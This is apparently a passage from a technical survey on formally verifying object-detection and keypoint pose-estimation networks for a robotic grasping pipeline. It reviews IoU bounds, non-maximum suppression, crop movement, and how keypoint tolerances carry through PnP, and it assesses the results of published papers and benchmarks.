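Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, start from the ways in which an altered image can mislead a detector. Turned around, these give the properties to prove:

- No missed object: every real object has a box of the right class that overlaps it well enough.
- No false object: every box in the list belongs to a real object.
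- No wrong class: the box around a bracket has the label "bracket".
- No misplaced box: the overlap between the box and the object stays above a threshold.

If the detector misses the bracket, the arm stays idle, and if it mistakes a reflection for a bracket, the arm reaches for a bracket that isn't there. Raviv and colleagues point out that counting boxes doesn't rule out either failure, because a detector that makes both errors at once still returns one box.

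As with poses, a proof of accuracy must compare against the object's true box, not the box detected in the unaltered image. Raviv and colleagues describe the misplaced-box test as a comparison with the original detection, but their formula uses the true box.

### Bounding the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

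$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}.$$

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A common threshold is 0.5.

A verifier for neural networks can bound the position of each edge, but IoU multiplies and divides these positions, so it needs separate treatment. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, found an exact solution. Moving one edge away from its true position never raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to check. (If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the lower bound is zero.)

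Suppose the bracket's true box is 192 pixels square and each edge may move by up to 6 pixels.

| Position of the edges | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 pixels inwards | 32,400 | 36,864 | 0.879 |
| Whole box 6 pixels right and 6 down | 34,596 | 39,132 | 0.884 |
| All 6 pixels outwards | 36,864 | 41,616 | 0.886 |

The other combinations lie between the first and last rows, so the IoU is guaranteed to be at least 0.879. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds. It puts the shared area between 32,400 and 36,864 and the total area between 32,400 and 46,080, which gives an IoU between 0.70 and 1.14. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower one is too low to prove that the IoU meets a threshold of 0.75. The bounds are loose because the shared area appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic bounds each occurrence separately.

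Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA compared the two calculations on small convolutional networks that output exactly one box. One network finds a handwritten digit on a black background. The other finds the runway in synthetic 256-by-256-pixel images of an approach to Reykjavik airport. The table gives the percentage of runway images for which the IoU provably stays above 0.5, with CROWN used to bound the box edges.

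| Change to the image | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Independent noise of 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Independent noise of 0.0008 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness shift of 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness shift of 0.006 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness shift of 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |

The exact bound takes negligible time compared with bounding the network, so there is no reason to use the looser one. The exact bound can't make up for poor bounds on the edges, though. With plain intervals instead of CROWN in the first step, no image passed.

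The changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level, which is less than an 8-bit camera can record, and a brightness shift of 0.008 is about two levels. The results also varied with distance from the runway. For a brightness shift of only 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in an image taken far away. Distant objects have smaller boxes, so the same pixel error lowers their IoU more. For example, if every edge of a box 20 pixels square moves inwards by 6 pixels, the IoU is 0.16.

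For a pipeline, an IoU of 0.5 is a weak requirement. If the bracket's box moves 64 pixels sideways, its IoU is still exactly 0.5, but the crop has lost a third of the bracket. Cohen and colleagues compute ranges for the individual edges before computing the IoU, and those ranges are more useful to the next stage.

### Putting the overlap into the network

Raviv and colleagues build the IoU test into the network as extra layers, so that an existing verifier can check the whole property. The division disappears if the condition $\text{IoU} > \tau$ takes the form

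$$|A \cap B| - \tau\,|A \cup B| > 0.$$

The corners of the shared rectangle are maxima and minima of box coordinates, which ReLUs can represent. But each area is a width times a height, and both depend on the image, so the verifier also has to bound products, as it does for attention layers. The encoding is therefore not piecewise linear, although Raviv and colleagues describe it that way.

With several objects, extra layers have to match boxes to objects. Each possible pair needs a yes-or-no value for whether the box fits the object, and every box and every object must have exactly one match. Raviv and colleagues approximate these values with a steep but smooth curve, which makes the check incomplete. They also express the condition that at least one box is correct by requiring a sum of ReLU outputs to be at least zero. That is always true, so proving it doesn't show that any box is correct.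 The condition should require the sum to be strictly positive.

They used α,β-CROWN in two sets of experiments. In the first, they adapted the verifier to an unmodified network, the medium version of YOLOv5, which has 46 million parameters and 80 classes. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors that predict all boxes in a single pass. Because of memory limits, they had to shrink the photographs to 64 by 48 pixels. With noise of 0.01 per pixel, the verifier found images that made the detector misplace a box beyond the allowed threshold, and other attacks produced wrong labels, extra boxes and missing ones. Every other attempt timed out. The paper's conclusion mentions proofs of robustness for YOLOv5, but its results section contains none.

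The second set added the extra layers to small networks from Cohen and colleagues. The verifier proved that the digit and runway boxes stay in place for noise of 0.0001 and found counterexamples for noise of 0.01. Raviv and colleagues report the same pattern for all the images but do not give the number of cases or the noise level at which proofs begin to fail. The second method therefore works on networks of a size that Cohen and colleagues' method can also handle. On the larger network, only the search for failures succeeded.

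### The YOLO benchmark

The 2025 verification competition included, outside its main track, a simplified YOLO detector that is closer to a real detector than these small networks. It is a version of YOLOv2 with a reduced backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and divides them into a grid of 13 by 13 cells. For each cell it predicts five boxes with 25 numbers each, so the output has 125 × 13 × 13 = 21,125 numbers describing 845 boxes. If the image from the camera above the tray were shrunk to 52 pixels wide, the bracket's 192-pixel box would be about 5 pixels wide.

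The property, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, requires that for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The results for the 72 cases were:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 |

NNV's lead on the YOLO benchmark should be treated with caution, because Kaulen and colleagues don't state whether NNV used its probabilistic mode there. On CIFAR-100 in the same contest, at least 19 of NNV's 190 "verified" verdicts conflicted with counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. On the YOLO benchmark, no tool found a counterexample that could have exposed a false proof. The 61 cases α,β-CROWN verified are therefore the safer measure of what sound verification achieved.

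Those 61 proofs are still encouraging, because the network has many outputs and the property allows any of several boxes to satisfy it. But the property is weak because it sets no limit on the other boxes, so the detector may report any number of false objects. The description also includes no IoU threshold. A different box may satisfy the property for each altered image, so the proof doesn't establish which region the next stage will receive.

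Two other benchmarks show how much the input set matters. One uses a YOLO network for traffic signs and varies only two numbers. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 39 of its cases, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The other, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million inputs, the size of a 640 by 640 colour image. Both tools found counterexamples for all six of its cases, so the results don't show that either tool can complete a proof at that size.

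### Non-maximum suppression

The property in the YOLO benchmark applies to the raw output of the network. In practice, a detector usually predicts several boxes around the same object, and a further stage called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold, for example 0.25.
2. Sort the remaining boxes of each class by confidence.
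3. Keep the first box in the sorted list and delete every other box whose IoU with it is at least, say, 0.45.
4. Repeat step 3 with the boxes that are left, until none remain.

Suppose the network predicts two boxes for the bracket. Box A matches the true box and has a confidence of 0.80. Box B lies 48 pixels to the right, has a confidence of 0.78, and has an IoU of 0.6 with box A. NMS keeps A and deletes B. If the lamp dims slightly and A's confidence falls to 0.77, NMS keeps B instead. The final box jumps by 48 pixels, although neither predicted box moved.

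As with argmax, this jump rules out useful linear bounds. An exact encoding needs a binary variable for each comparison of confidences, and the benchmark's 845 boxes form 356,590 pairs. Each pair's IoU also involves products. The deletions depend on one another, since a deleted box can't delete others. If box A is deleted, box B may survive and delete a third box that A would not have deleted.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that earlier formal methods for detectors leave out NMS. A proof about the raw output therefore shows that the network predicts a good box, but not that the detector returns it. In the example, suppose the final box must have an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box. After the lamp dims, the raw output still contains box A, which is perfectly placed and has a confidence of 0.77. The raw output meets the requirement, but the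 detector returns box B, whose IoU is only 0.6.

Liu and colleagues avoid the sorting by describing the result of NMS with rules. One of these rules is that if NMS deletes a box with sufficient confidence, it must have kept another box of the same class that is at least as confident and overlaps the deleted one by at least the NMS threshold. Given a range for every output of the network, their check looks for a single box that meets two conditions throughout those ranges:

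- The box always has the right class, sufficient confidence and a high enough IoU with the true box.
- Any box that could delete it also has a high enough IoU with the true box.

If such a box exists, NMS either keeps it or replaces it with another acceptable box, so the final list always contains a correct detection. The check doesn't depend on the order of the other boxes. For the bracket, the check succeeds if the required IoU is 0.5, because box B would be an acceptable replacement, but fails if it is 0.7. A general-purpose solver runs the check as a mixed-integer program, with quadratic constraints because a box's area is the product of its width and height.

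The check is sound but incomplete, since different boxes might be safe in different parts of the ranges. In tests on full-size YOLO networks, Liu and colleagues estimate the ranges from random samples, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. They estimate that even basic bound propagation would need more than 5,000 GB of memory for 640 by 640 pixel images. For a small detector, a sound verifier could compute the ranges instead.

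If the tray only ever holds one bracket, the engineer can avoid NMS by training a network with a single output box, like those of Cohen and colleagues. If it can hold several, the pipeline needs some way to remove duplicate boxes.

### When the crop moves

Let $a$ and $b$ be the left and right edges of the detector's box. A point at horizontal position $p$ in the camera image appears in the 64-by-64-pixel crop at

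$$q = 64\,\frac{p - a}{b - a}.$$

The same formula applies vertically. If the box moves, the bracket shifts in the crop, and if the box changes size, the bracket stretches or shrinks. The input set for the keypoint network must therefore contain a crop for every box that the detector might return:

$$\mathcal{X}_2 = \{\text{crop}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{b}) : \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X},\; \mathbf{b} \in \mathcal{B}\}.$$

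Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of boxes that the first proof allows. Pairing every image with every box in $\mathcal{B}$ is an over-approximation, because the detector returns only one box for each image.

Detectors often work on a reduced image, which makes their errors larger in camera pixels. Suppose the detector receives the camera image at a third of its width and height, and a proof shows that each edge of its box stays within 2 pixels of the true position. That is 6 pixels in the camera image. If the true edges are at 0 and 192, a keypoint at 48 should appear at 16 in the 64-pixel crop. The code converts the keypoint network's prediction $q$ back to a camera position with $p = a + q\,(b - a)/64$, where $a$ and $b$ are the detected edges. The next table assumes a perfect keypoint network.

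| Position of the box | Prediction in the crop | Converted back (camera pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 48 |
| 6 pixels to the right | 14 | 48 |
| 6 pixels to the left | 18 | 48 |
| 6 pixels to the right, with the prediction for a box on the left | 18 | 60 |
| 6 pixels to the left, with the prediction for a box on the right | 14 | 36 |

The cases in the last two rows can't happen, but the proofs can't exclude them if they record only that the box moves by up to 6 pixels and that the prediction lies between 14 and 18. A 2-pixel uncertainty in the detector then becomes a 12-pixel error bound in the camera image, although the pipeline makes no error. For two keypoints 160 pixels apart, the proofs would allow a gap anywhere between 136 and 184 pixels. The computed distance to the bracket could then be wrong by up to 88 mm, while the grasp tolerates 7 mm.

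Cohen and colleagues discuss a pipeline of this kind, in which a detector finds the runway and a second network locates its four corners in the crop. To combine their detector results with those that Kouvaros, Lomuscio and others obtained for a corner network in 2023, they take the smaller of the changes that the two networks tolerate. For independent noise, every case for the detector passed at 0.0002 and every case for the corner network passed at 0.00000001, so they give the second figure for the whole pipeline. They call this combination naive, and it holds only if the crop stays fixed. Even a tiny movement of the detector's box can change a pixel at a sharp edge by more than the corner network's limit.

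The combined percentages may also overstate how many images pass both stages. For a brightness shift of 0.006, Cohen and colleagues list 80% for the pipeline because each stage reaches at least 80% on its own. If the stages fail on different images, as few as 60% might pass both, even with a fixed crop.

Proofs that start from cropped images assume that the crop is fixed. A verifier can sometimes prove this for a given range of lighting changes. For example, if the code rounds each edge of the crop to the nearest whole pixel and the verifier shows that an edge stays between 101.6 and 102.3, the rounded edge is always 102. If all four edges round to constant values, the crop doesn't move, and a proof for the second stage over the same lighting changes applies.

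If the edges move further, the engineer can verify each possible crop separately, with its resizing added as a linear layer in front of the keypoint network. With 13 whole-pixel positions for each edge, there are $13^4 = 28{,}561$ crops, which would take about eight hours per photograph at one second each. The methods for bounding a shift or change of scale can cover many positions at once, which reduces the number of separate checks but gives looser bounds.

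Redesigning the crop helps more. The camera's distance from the tray hardly varies, so the code can cut out a square of fixed size around the centre of the detector's box. Only the position then changes, and an uncertainty of 6 pixels in each direction leaves $13^2 = 169$ possible crops. If the code also rounds the centre to the nearest multiple of 16 pixels, at most two horizontal and two vertical positions remain, which gives at most four crops. The square then needs a margin of at least 14 pixels on every side, 6 for the detector's error and 8 for the rounding. The keypoint network also has to be accurate when the bracket is off-centre.

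The detector's proof must still include non-maximum suppression (NMS), or the list of crops may omit one that the box can jump to. If the list is complete, each proof about the keypoint network covers one known crop. Converting back to camera coordinates then adds no uncertainty, so the 12-pixel bound in the example no longer applies.

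## Carrying the guarantee from keypoints to pose

With a complete list of crops, the engineer knows which images the keypoint network can receive. But a proof about the network's output bounds the error in pixels, while the gripper's tolerance is in millimetres and degrees. PnP converts pixel errors into pose errors. Most of the evidence on how to carry a guarantee through PnP comes from three papers about aircraft.

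### Keypoints that must not move

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) verified part of a prototype that Boeing developed for landing an aircraft by camera. The system uses 16 keypoints on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The code shrinks each photograph from 4000 by 3096 pixels to 112 by 112 and converts it to greyscale. A network with 75 layers and about 2 million parameters then produces one heatmap per keypoint, and PnP computes the pose from the peaks of the 16 heatmaps.

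The property to prove is that every peak stays at the same pixel as for the unaltered image. This avoids any analysis of PnP, because identical keypoints give an identical pose. The property is stricter than necessary, since a one-pixel shift in any of the 16 peaks counts as a failure. Because the reference is the network's own prediction, a proof doesn't show that the pose is correct.

The network passes features from early layers directly to late ones, which the verifier Venus could not handle at the time. Kouvaros and colleagues extended Venus and made it start with bounds that are quick to compute. These showed that the inputs to many ReLUs never change sign, so Venus had to compute the more precise bounds only for the rest. The table gives the results for 20 photographs, with a limit of three hours per case.

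| Change | Range | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

(The formula for contrast multiplies the image by a number in the stated range, which would turn it almost black. The intended factor is presumably one plus that number.)

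The brightness and contrast results are good for a network of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness shift of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, and Venus settled every case. The proofs for independent noise mean very little, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a change of 0.00000001 for any pixel brighter than a quarter of the maximum. The network tolerated more noise when it affected only small squares around the keypoints. At a noise level of 0.01, every image passed with squares of size 2, but none passed with squares of size 64.

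Some counterexamples look identical to the original photograph, and Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to cause pose errors in use. They don't report how large those errors would be. One pixel of the shrunken image covers about 36 by 28 pixels of the original, so moving a keypoint by one pixel could matter, but it could also have little effect if the other 15 keypoints stay in place. SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an interview published by the research group at Imperial College London, lists requirements on the whole system as future work.

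### From pose errors to keypoint errors

Luo and colleagues' pipeline estimates the pose of an airliner parked at an airport, using a dataset of 7,320 photographs. The basic pose tolerance is 10° about each axis, 4 m along two axes and 20 m along the third. They work backwards from this tolerance to find which errors in the 23 keypoints keep the pose within it.

PnP chooses the pose $\xi$, a list of six numbers, that minimises a cost $G(\xi, \mathbf{v})$, where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the 46 keypoint coordinates. At the minimum, the slope of $G$ with respect to the pose is zero. If the keypoints move by a small amount $\delta\mathbf{v}$, the pose has to move by some $\delta\xi$ that makes the slope zero again. To first order, this means

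$$G_{\xi\xi}\,\delta\xi + G_{\xi v}\,\delta\mathbf{v} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\xi = \mathbf{M}\,\delta\mathbf{v} \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbf{M} = -G_{\xi\xi}^{-1}\,G_{\xi v}.$$

Here $G_{\xi\xi}$ contains the second derivatives of the cost with respect to the pose, and $G_{\xi v}$ contains the mixed derivatives. Each entry of the 6-by-46 matrix $\mathbf{M}$ is the change in one pose coordinate per pixel of movement in one keypoint coordinate. The formula requires $G_{\xi\xi}$ to be invertible, and it isn't if the keypoints don't determine the pose.

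The pose tolerance becomes a set of linear inequalities on the keypoint errors, $|\mathbf{M}\,\delta\mathbf{v}| \le \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. The errors that satisfy them form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

For the bracket, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the horizontal errors of the left and right keypoints in camera pixels. With the bracket in the middle of the view, the pose errors are approximately

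$$\text{sideways: } 0.3125\,(e_1 + e_2) \text{ mm}, \qquad \text{distance: } 3.125\,(e_1 - e_2) \text{ mm}.$$

The tolerances of 2 mm and 7 mm therefore require $|e_1 + e_2| \le 6.4$ and $|e_1 - e_2| \le 2.24$. For example, both keypoints can move 3 pixels to the right, but they can't move apart by 3 pixels.

### Giving each keypoint its own tolerance

Luo and colleagues note that existing verifiers could not check a condition that links several keypoints. They therefore replace the polytope with a box inside it, in which each coordinate $j$ has its own tolerance $d_j$. In the worst case, every error has the sign that does the most harm, so the box fits inside the polytope if

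$$\sum_j |M_{ij}|\, d_j \le \epsilon_i \qquad \text{for each pose coordinate } i.$$

The bracket's two tolerances must add up to at most 2.24 pixels, so each keypoint gets 1.12. The resulting square covers only 17.5% of the polytope's area and excludes the harmless case in which both keypoints move 3 pixels to the right.

With 46 coordinates, there are many ways to divide the tolerance. Luo and colleagues choose whole numbers $d_j$ that solve

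$$\max\; w_1 \prod_j d_j + w_2\,\Delta \qquad \text{with } d_j \ge \Delta \;\text{ and }\; \kappa \sum_j |M_{ij}|\,d_j \le \epsilon_i.$$

The product favours a box with a large volume, and $\Delta$ keeps the smallest tolerance from being too small. The factor $\kappa$ is a safety margin for the error in the linear approximation. A value of 1 gives no margin, and 1.5 shrinks the box by about a third. Most keypoints have similar tolerances in both directions. Two on opposite sides of the fuselage have a larger horizontal tolerance, and two on its centre line have a larger vertical one.

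### Turning heatmap cells into classes

The network must keep each heatmap's peak inside its own rectangle. As with the earlier 5-by-5 block, the exact condition contains thousands of "or"s. Luo and colleagues avoid them by verifying a modified network, which they call the proxy model.

The original network applies softmax to each heatmap. It then returns either the position of the peak or the average position weighted by the softmax probabilities. The proxy instead divides the raw heatmap into cells, averages the scores in each cell and returns the cell with the highest average. If the tolerance is $d$ pixels on either side, each cell is

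$$s = 2d + 1$$

pixels wide. Padding at the edge shifts the grid until one cell is centred on the true keypoint. The pixels in that cell are then exactly the acceptable positions.

A tolerance of 3 pixels gives cells of 7 by 7 pixels. A 64-by-64 heatmap has 4,096 pixels but only about 10 by 10 such cells, so the proxy is a classifier with about 100 classes. The property to verify is that the correct cell's average exceeds that of each of the other 99 or so cells. Verifiers handle this form best, because the conditions are linear and all of them must hold. Tolerances differ between keypoints, so each heatmap has its own cell size.

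To apply the proxy's result to the original network, Luo and colleagues assume that every heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric about it. Under this assumption, the cell with the highest average has its centre closest to the peak. They prove that the correct cell then has the highest average if and only if the original network's prediction is within tolerance.

Without symmetry, the proxy can pass while the original network fails. Take one row of six pixels with a true keypoint at pixel 2 and a tolerance of 1 pixel:

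| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the cell | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The proxy selects the first cell, which is correct. The original network finds the peak at pixel 4, two pixels from the truth. The weighted average doesn't help. Softmax gives pixel 4 about 95% of the weight, so the prediction is 3.9.

Luo and colleagues checked the assumption statistically on 3,000 photographs and 4,000 altered copies. They measured the skewness of each heatmap, the gaps between its mean, median and peak, and the spread of its middle half. All were small for heatmaps 256 pixels wide, so most heatmaps are roughly symmetric with one clear peak. But the proof is valid only if this is true of every image in the input set, including the blends they did not sample. They also ran the check on the larger of their two networks, but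 most of the verification results are for the smaller one.

### What the separate tolerances could prove

The smaller network takes 64 by 64 pixel images and has 657,000 parameters. Luo and colleagues verified it with ModelVerification.jl on 200 photographs. Their occlusion tests use convex hulls of pasted-in objects, which are up to 150 pixels across and mostly semi-transparent, so the occlusion results are weaker than they appear. The table gives the verified rates as percentages.

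| Change | 10° tolerance, no margin | 15° tolerance, no margin | 10° tolerance, $\kappa = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±2 of 255 levels | 56.0 | 88.5 | 14.8 |
| Contrast, ±1% | 56.0 | 87.4 | 17.3 |
| Two objects beside the aircraft | 55.0 | 88.5 | 16.9 |
| Four objects beside the aircraft | 55.3 | 85.5 | 16.7 |
| Two objects over the aircraft | 42.2 | 74.1 | 13.1 |
| Four objects over the aircraft | 28.0 | 50.4 | 10.6 |

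The position tolerances scale with the angles, so the middle column allows 6, 6 and 30 m. Average times ranged from 12 seconds to about 6 minutes per case. Cases with tighter tolerances took longer because smaller cells mean more classes.

The rates in the first four rows are nearly the same, although the changes to the image are very different. Even for a contrast change of 0.05%, which alters a pixel by at most an eighth of a grey level, the rate was only 57.0%. So the image changes can't be the main reason for the failures. More likely, some of the network's keypoints already lie outside their boxes in the original photograph, even though the pose computed from all 23 is acceptable. The low rates therefore reflect the boxes more than the network's robustness.

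The larger network is a ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters and 256-by-256-pixel inputs. Luo and colleagues tested it only with the 15° tolerance, no margin, and squares of 3 by 3 random pixels as occluders. With the squares away from the aircraft, they verified 93.5% of cases in an average of 314 seconds. With a square over a keypoint, the rate was 94.0%, but the average time rose to 1,572 seconds. These runs show that the method can handle a network of this size, but the squares are too small to show how the network would perform with a person or a vehicle in front of the aircraft.

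### Checking the keypoints jointly

Luo and Liu drop both the boxes and the proxy. Their verifier first computes a zonotope $\mathcal{Z}$ that contains every set of heatmaps the network can produce for the input set:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{ \mathbf{C} + \sum_k \alpha_k \mathbf{G}_k \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1 \Big\}.$$

$\mathbf{C}$ and each $\mathbf{G}_k$ have 94,208 entries, one for each pixel of each heatmap. The heatmaps share the noise terms $\alpha_k$, so the zonotope can represent a darker image shifting the scores in two of them at once.

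The method then searches for a violation with a mixed-integer linear program. The solver looks for noise terms, whole-number keypoint errors and a marked pixel in each heatmap that meet four conditions:

1. The heatmaps belong to the zonotope.
2. The keypoint errors break at least one of the inequalities that define the polytope.
3. Each marked pixel lies at the true keypoint plus its error.
4. Each marked pixel scores at least as high as every pixel that is acceptable for that keypoint in some allowed combination.

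If no solution exists, no image in the input set can move the keypoints outside the polytope, which proves the property. If the solver finds a solution, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope may contain heatmaps that the network never produces.

Luo and Liu illustrate the gain with a 3-by-3 image and two keypoints, one in the centre and one in the top left corner. Each keypoint has two errors, and the four errors must add up to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible combinations of errors, 30 meet this constraint and so lie in the polytope. The older method covers only 3, because it allows the first keypoint to move one pixel horizontally and fixes everything else.

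In one version of the example, the first keypoint's correct pixel scores between −2 and 2, and every other pixel in its heatmap scores at most −4.9. The peak can't move, so the method can discard the other pixels before it calls the solver. The same is true of the second keypoint, which makes the proof immediate. This pruning is essential for real heatmaps. In the tests with four objects beside the aircraft at the basic tolerance, it cut the yes-or-no unknowns from about 94,200 to an average of 53. With objects over the aircraft, more pixels could become the peak, and 818 unknowns remained.

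### The two methods and a test compared

Luo and Liu ran both methods on the smaller network and also tested 100 random images from each hull. The table gives the results for one object beside the aircraft.

| Tolerance | Photographs | Passed the test | Joint method | Separate tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 | 100% | 99.5% (199) | 47.5% (95) |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% (196) | 0% |
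| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% (136) | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 88.7% (86) | 10.3% (10) | 0% |

The number of eligible photographs falls because a photograph counts only if the keypoints in the unaltered image already meet the tolerance. At 1°, more than half of the photographs fail that test. The 10 proofs at 1° cover 10.3% of the eligible photographs but only 5% of the original 200. An engineer who needs that accuracy has to improve the network's accuracy on unaltered images before working on robustness.

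At the basic tolerance, the joint method proves almost every case that passes testing, so dividing the tolerance into boxes was the main weakness of the older method. At tighter tolerances, the zonotope's over-approximation is probably the main obstacle, though at 1° testing also found real failures in 11 of the 97 cases.

Brightness shifts of up to 2 levels gave similar results, with rates of 99.0%, 100%, 63.7% and 7.2% from the loosest tolerance to the tightest. Objects over the aircraft were harder:

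| Objects over the aircraft | Photographs | Joint method | Separate tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 192 | 77.1% | 41.1% |
| 3 | 157 | 64.3% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 126 | 51.6% | 31.0% |

These figures are for the basic tolerance, where every case passed the test. Here the number of photographs falls because Luo and Liu placed 20 objects at random on each photograph and most missed the aircraft. Some photographs therefore had too few overlapping versions for the larger hulls, so the rows don't all cover the same photographs. With two objects over the aircraft, the joint method verified 148 cases at the basic tolerance but 150 at half of it. This is inconsistent, because a proof for the stricter tolerance also covers the looser one. The solver's settings or a time limit might explain it.

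At the basic tolerance, the joint method was slower, especially with objects over the aircraft. It took an average of 12 seconds for one object beside the aircraft and 231 seconds for four objects over it, compared with 8 and 66 seconds for the older method. At 1° with objects beside the aircraft, it was faster because the solver usually found a possible violation quickly and stopped. Luo and Liu don't report results for the ResNet-18.

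### How far to trust the linear step

Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound for keypoints. If it returns "verified", every image in the hull gives keypoint errors inside the polytope. The proof doesn't assume symmetric heatmaps, but it applies only to networks that take the heatmap's peak as the keypoint. The pose tolerance still enters through the matrix $\mathbf{M}$, so there is no proof that every point in the polytope gives an acceptable pose. The test doesn't check this either, because it compares the keypoints with the same polytope and never runs PnP.

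For the bracket, the linear formula allows the gap between the keypoints to shrink by 2.24 pixels, to 157.76. The computed distance is then 507.1 mm, which is 7.1 mm too far and exceeds the 7 mm tolerance. The exact limits are 2.21 pixels inwards and 2.27 outwards. A safety factor of 1.02 would cover this small error, but the error can be much larger with 23 keypoints, three angles and a tolerance of 10°.

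Luo and colleagues tested their boxes by sampling. For each of 3,000 photographs, they drew 5,000 random corners of the box, where every keypoint coordinate is off by its full tolerance in one direction or the other. They then ran PnP and counted how often the pose stayed within tolerance.

| Tolerance | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 1.5$ | $\kappa = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10° | 99.8978% | 99.9993% | 100% |
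| 15° | 99.6596% | 99.9887% | 100% |
| 20° | 98.8339% | 99.9890% | 99.9999% |

Luo and colleagues call this share probabilistic soundness. At 10° without a margin, about 15,000 of the 15 million samples broke the pose tolerance, so the boxes used to obtain the 56% verified rates contain keypoint errors known to be unacceptable. With $\kappa = 1.5$, only about 100 samples broke the tolerance, but the verified rate drops to around 15%. They report no verified rates for $\kappa = 2$.

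The table also shows that the linear formula can underestimate the pose error by a factor of more than two. The box depends only on the tolerance divided by $\kappa$, so the boxes for 10° with $\kappa = 1$ and for 20° with $\kappa = 2$ should be identical. According to the linear formula, no pose error in that box exceeds the 10° tolerance or its counterpart in metres, but in about one sample in a million, the error exceeded twice the tolerance.

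Luo and colleagues conclude that a verified pipeline is robust "with high probability". That probability refers to randomly chosen corners of each box, but the network's real errors follow a different pattern, and a proof must cover the worst one. Each box has $2^{46}$ (about 70 trillion) corners, so 5,000 samples per photograph cover almost none of them. Because PnP is nonlinear, the worst error may not even lie at a corner.

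The second measure, probabilistic completeness, is the share of poses within tolerance whose projected keypoints all fall inside the box. Luo and colleagues estimated it by drawing such poses at random. At 10° without a margin, the share was about 1 in 33,000. Requiring each of the six pose errors to stay within 18% of its tolerance would give about the same share. A failed proof under this method therefore provides almost no information about the pipeline.

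Neither figure carries over to the joint method, because the polytope is far larger than the box. The polytope also restricts only six combinations of the 46 errors, so under the linear formula the keypoints can move in at least 40 independent directions without changing the pose. In those directions, only the edges of the image limit the polytope. It therefore contains keypoint errors of dozens of pixels that cancel out under the linear formula, which is unreliable for errors that large. In practice, the network's peaks probably stay close to the truth, since pruning leaves so few candidates when the objects are beside the aircraft, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. The engineer could add a limit on each keypoint's error to the polytope, since the solver accepts any set of linear inequalities.

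### What a rigorous bound would need

Luo and colleagues think an exact bound is hard to derive because the accuracy of the linear formula depends on the pose. An engineer could bound the second derivatives of the PnP solution over the whole set of allowed keypoint errors and add the resulting remainder to the linear estimate. The engineer would also have to show that $G_{\xi\xi}$ stays invertible throughout that set and that the PnP solver doesn't stop at a different local minimum, a possibility the linear formula ignores.

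A cruder bound avoids the derivatives. Let $\pi(\xi)$ be the list of keypoint positions obtained by projecting the object at pose $\xi$ into the image, $\xi^*$ the true pose and $\hat\xi$ the pose that PnP returns. Suppose the verifier has proved that the predicted keypoints $\mathbf{v}$ are close to the true ones, $\|\mathbf{v} - \pi(\xi^*)\| \le \rho$, where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. If the returned pose fits the predictions equally well, $\|\pi(\hat\xi) - \mathbf{v}\| \le \rho$, the triangle inequality gives

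$$\|\pi(\hat\xi) - \pi(\xi^*)\| \le 2\rho.$$

It is then enough to show that every pose outside the tolerance would move the projected keypoints by more than $2\rho$. This check involves only the pinhole formula and the six pose numbers, not the network, so a program can do it by splitting the range of poses into small parts and bounding the keypoint movement in each.

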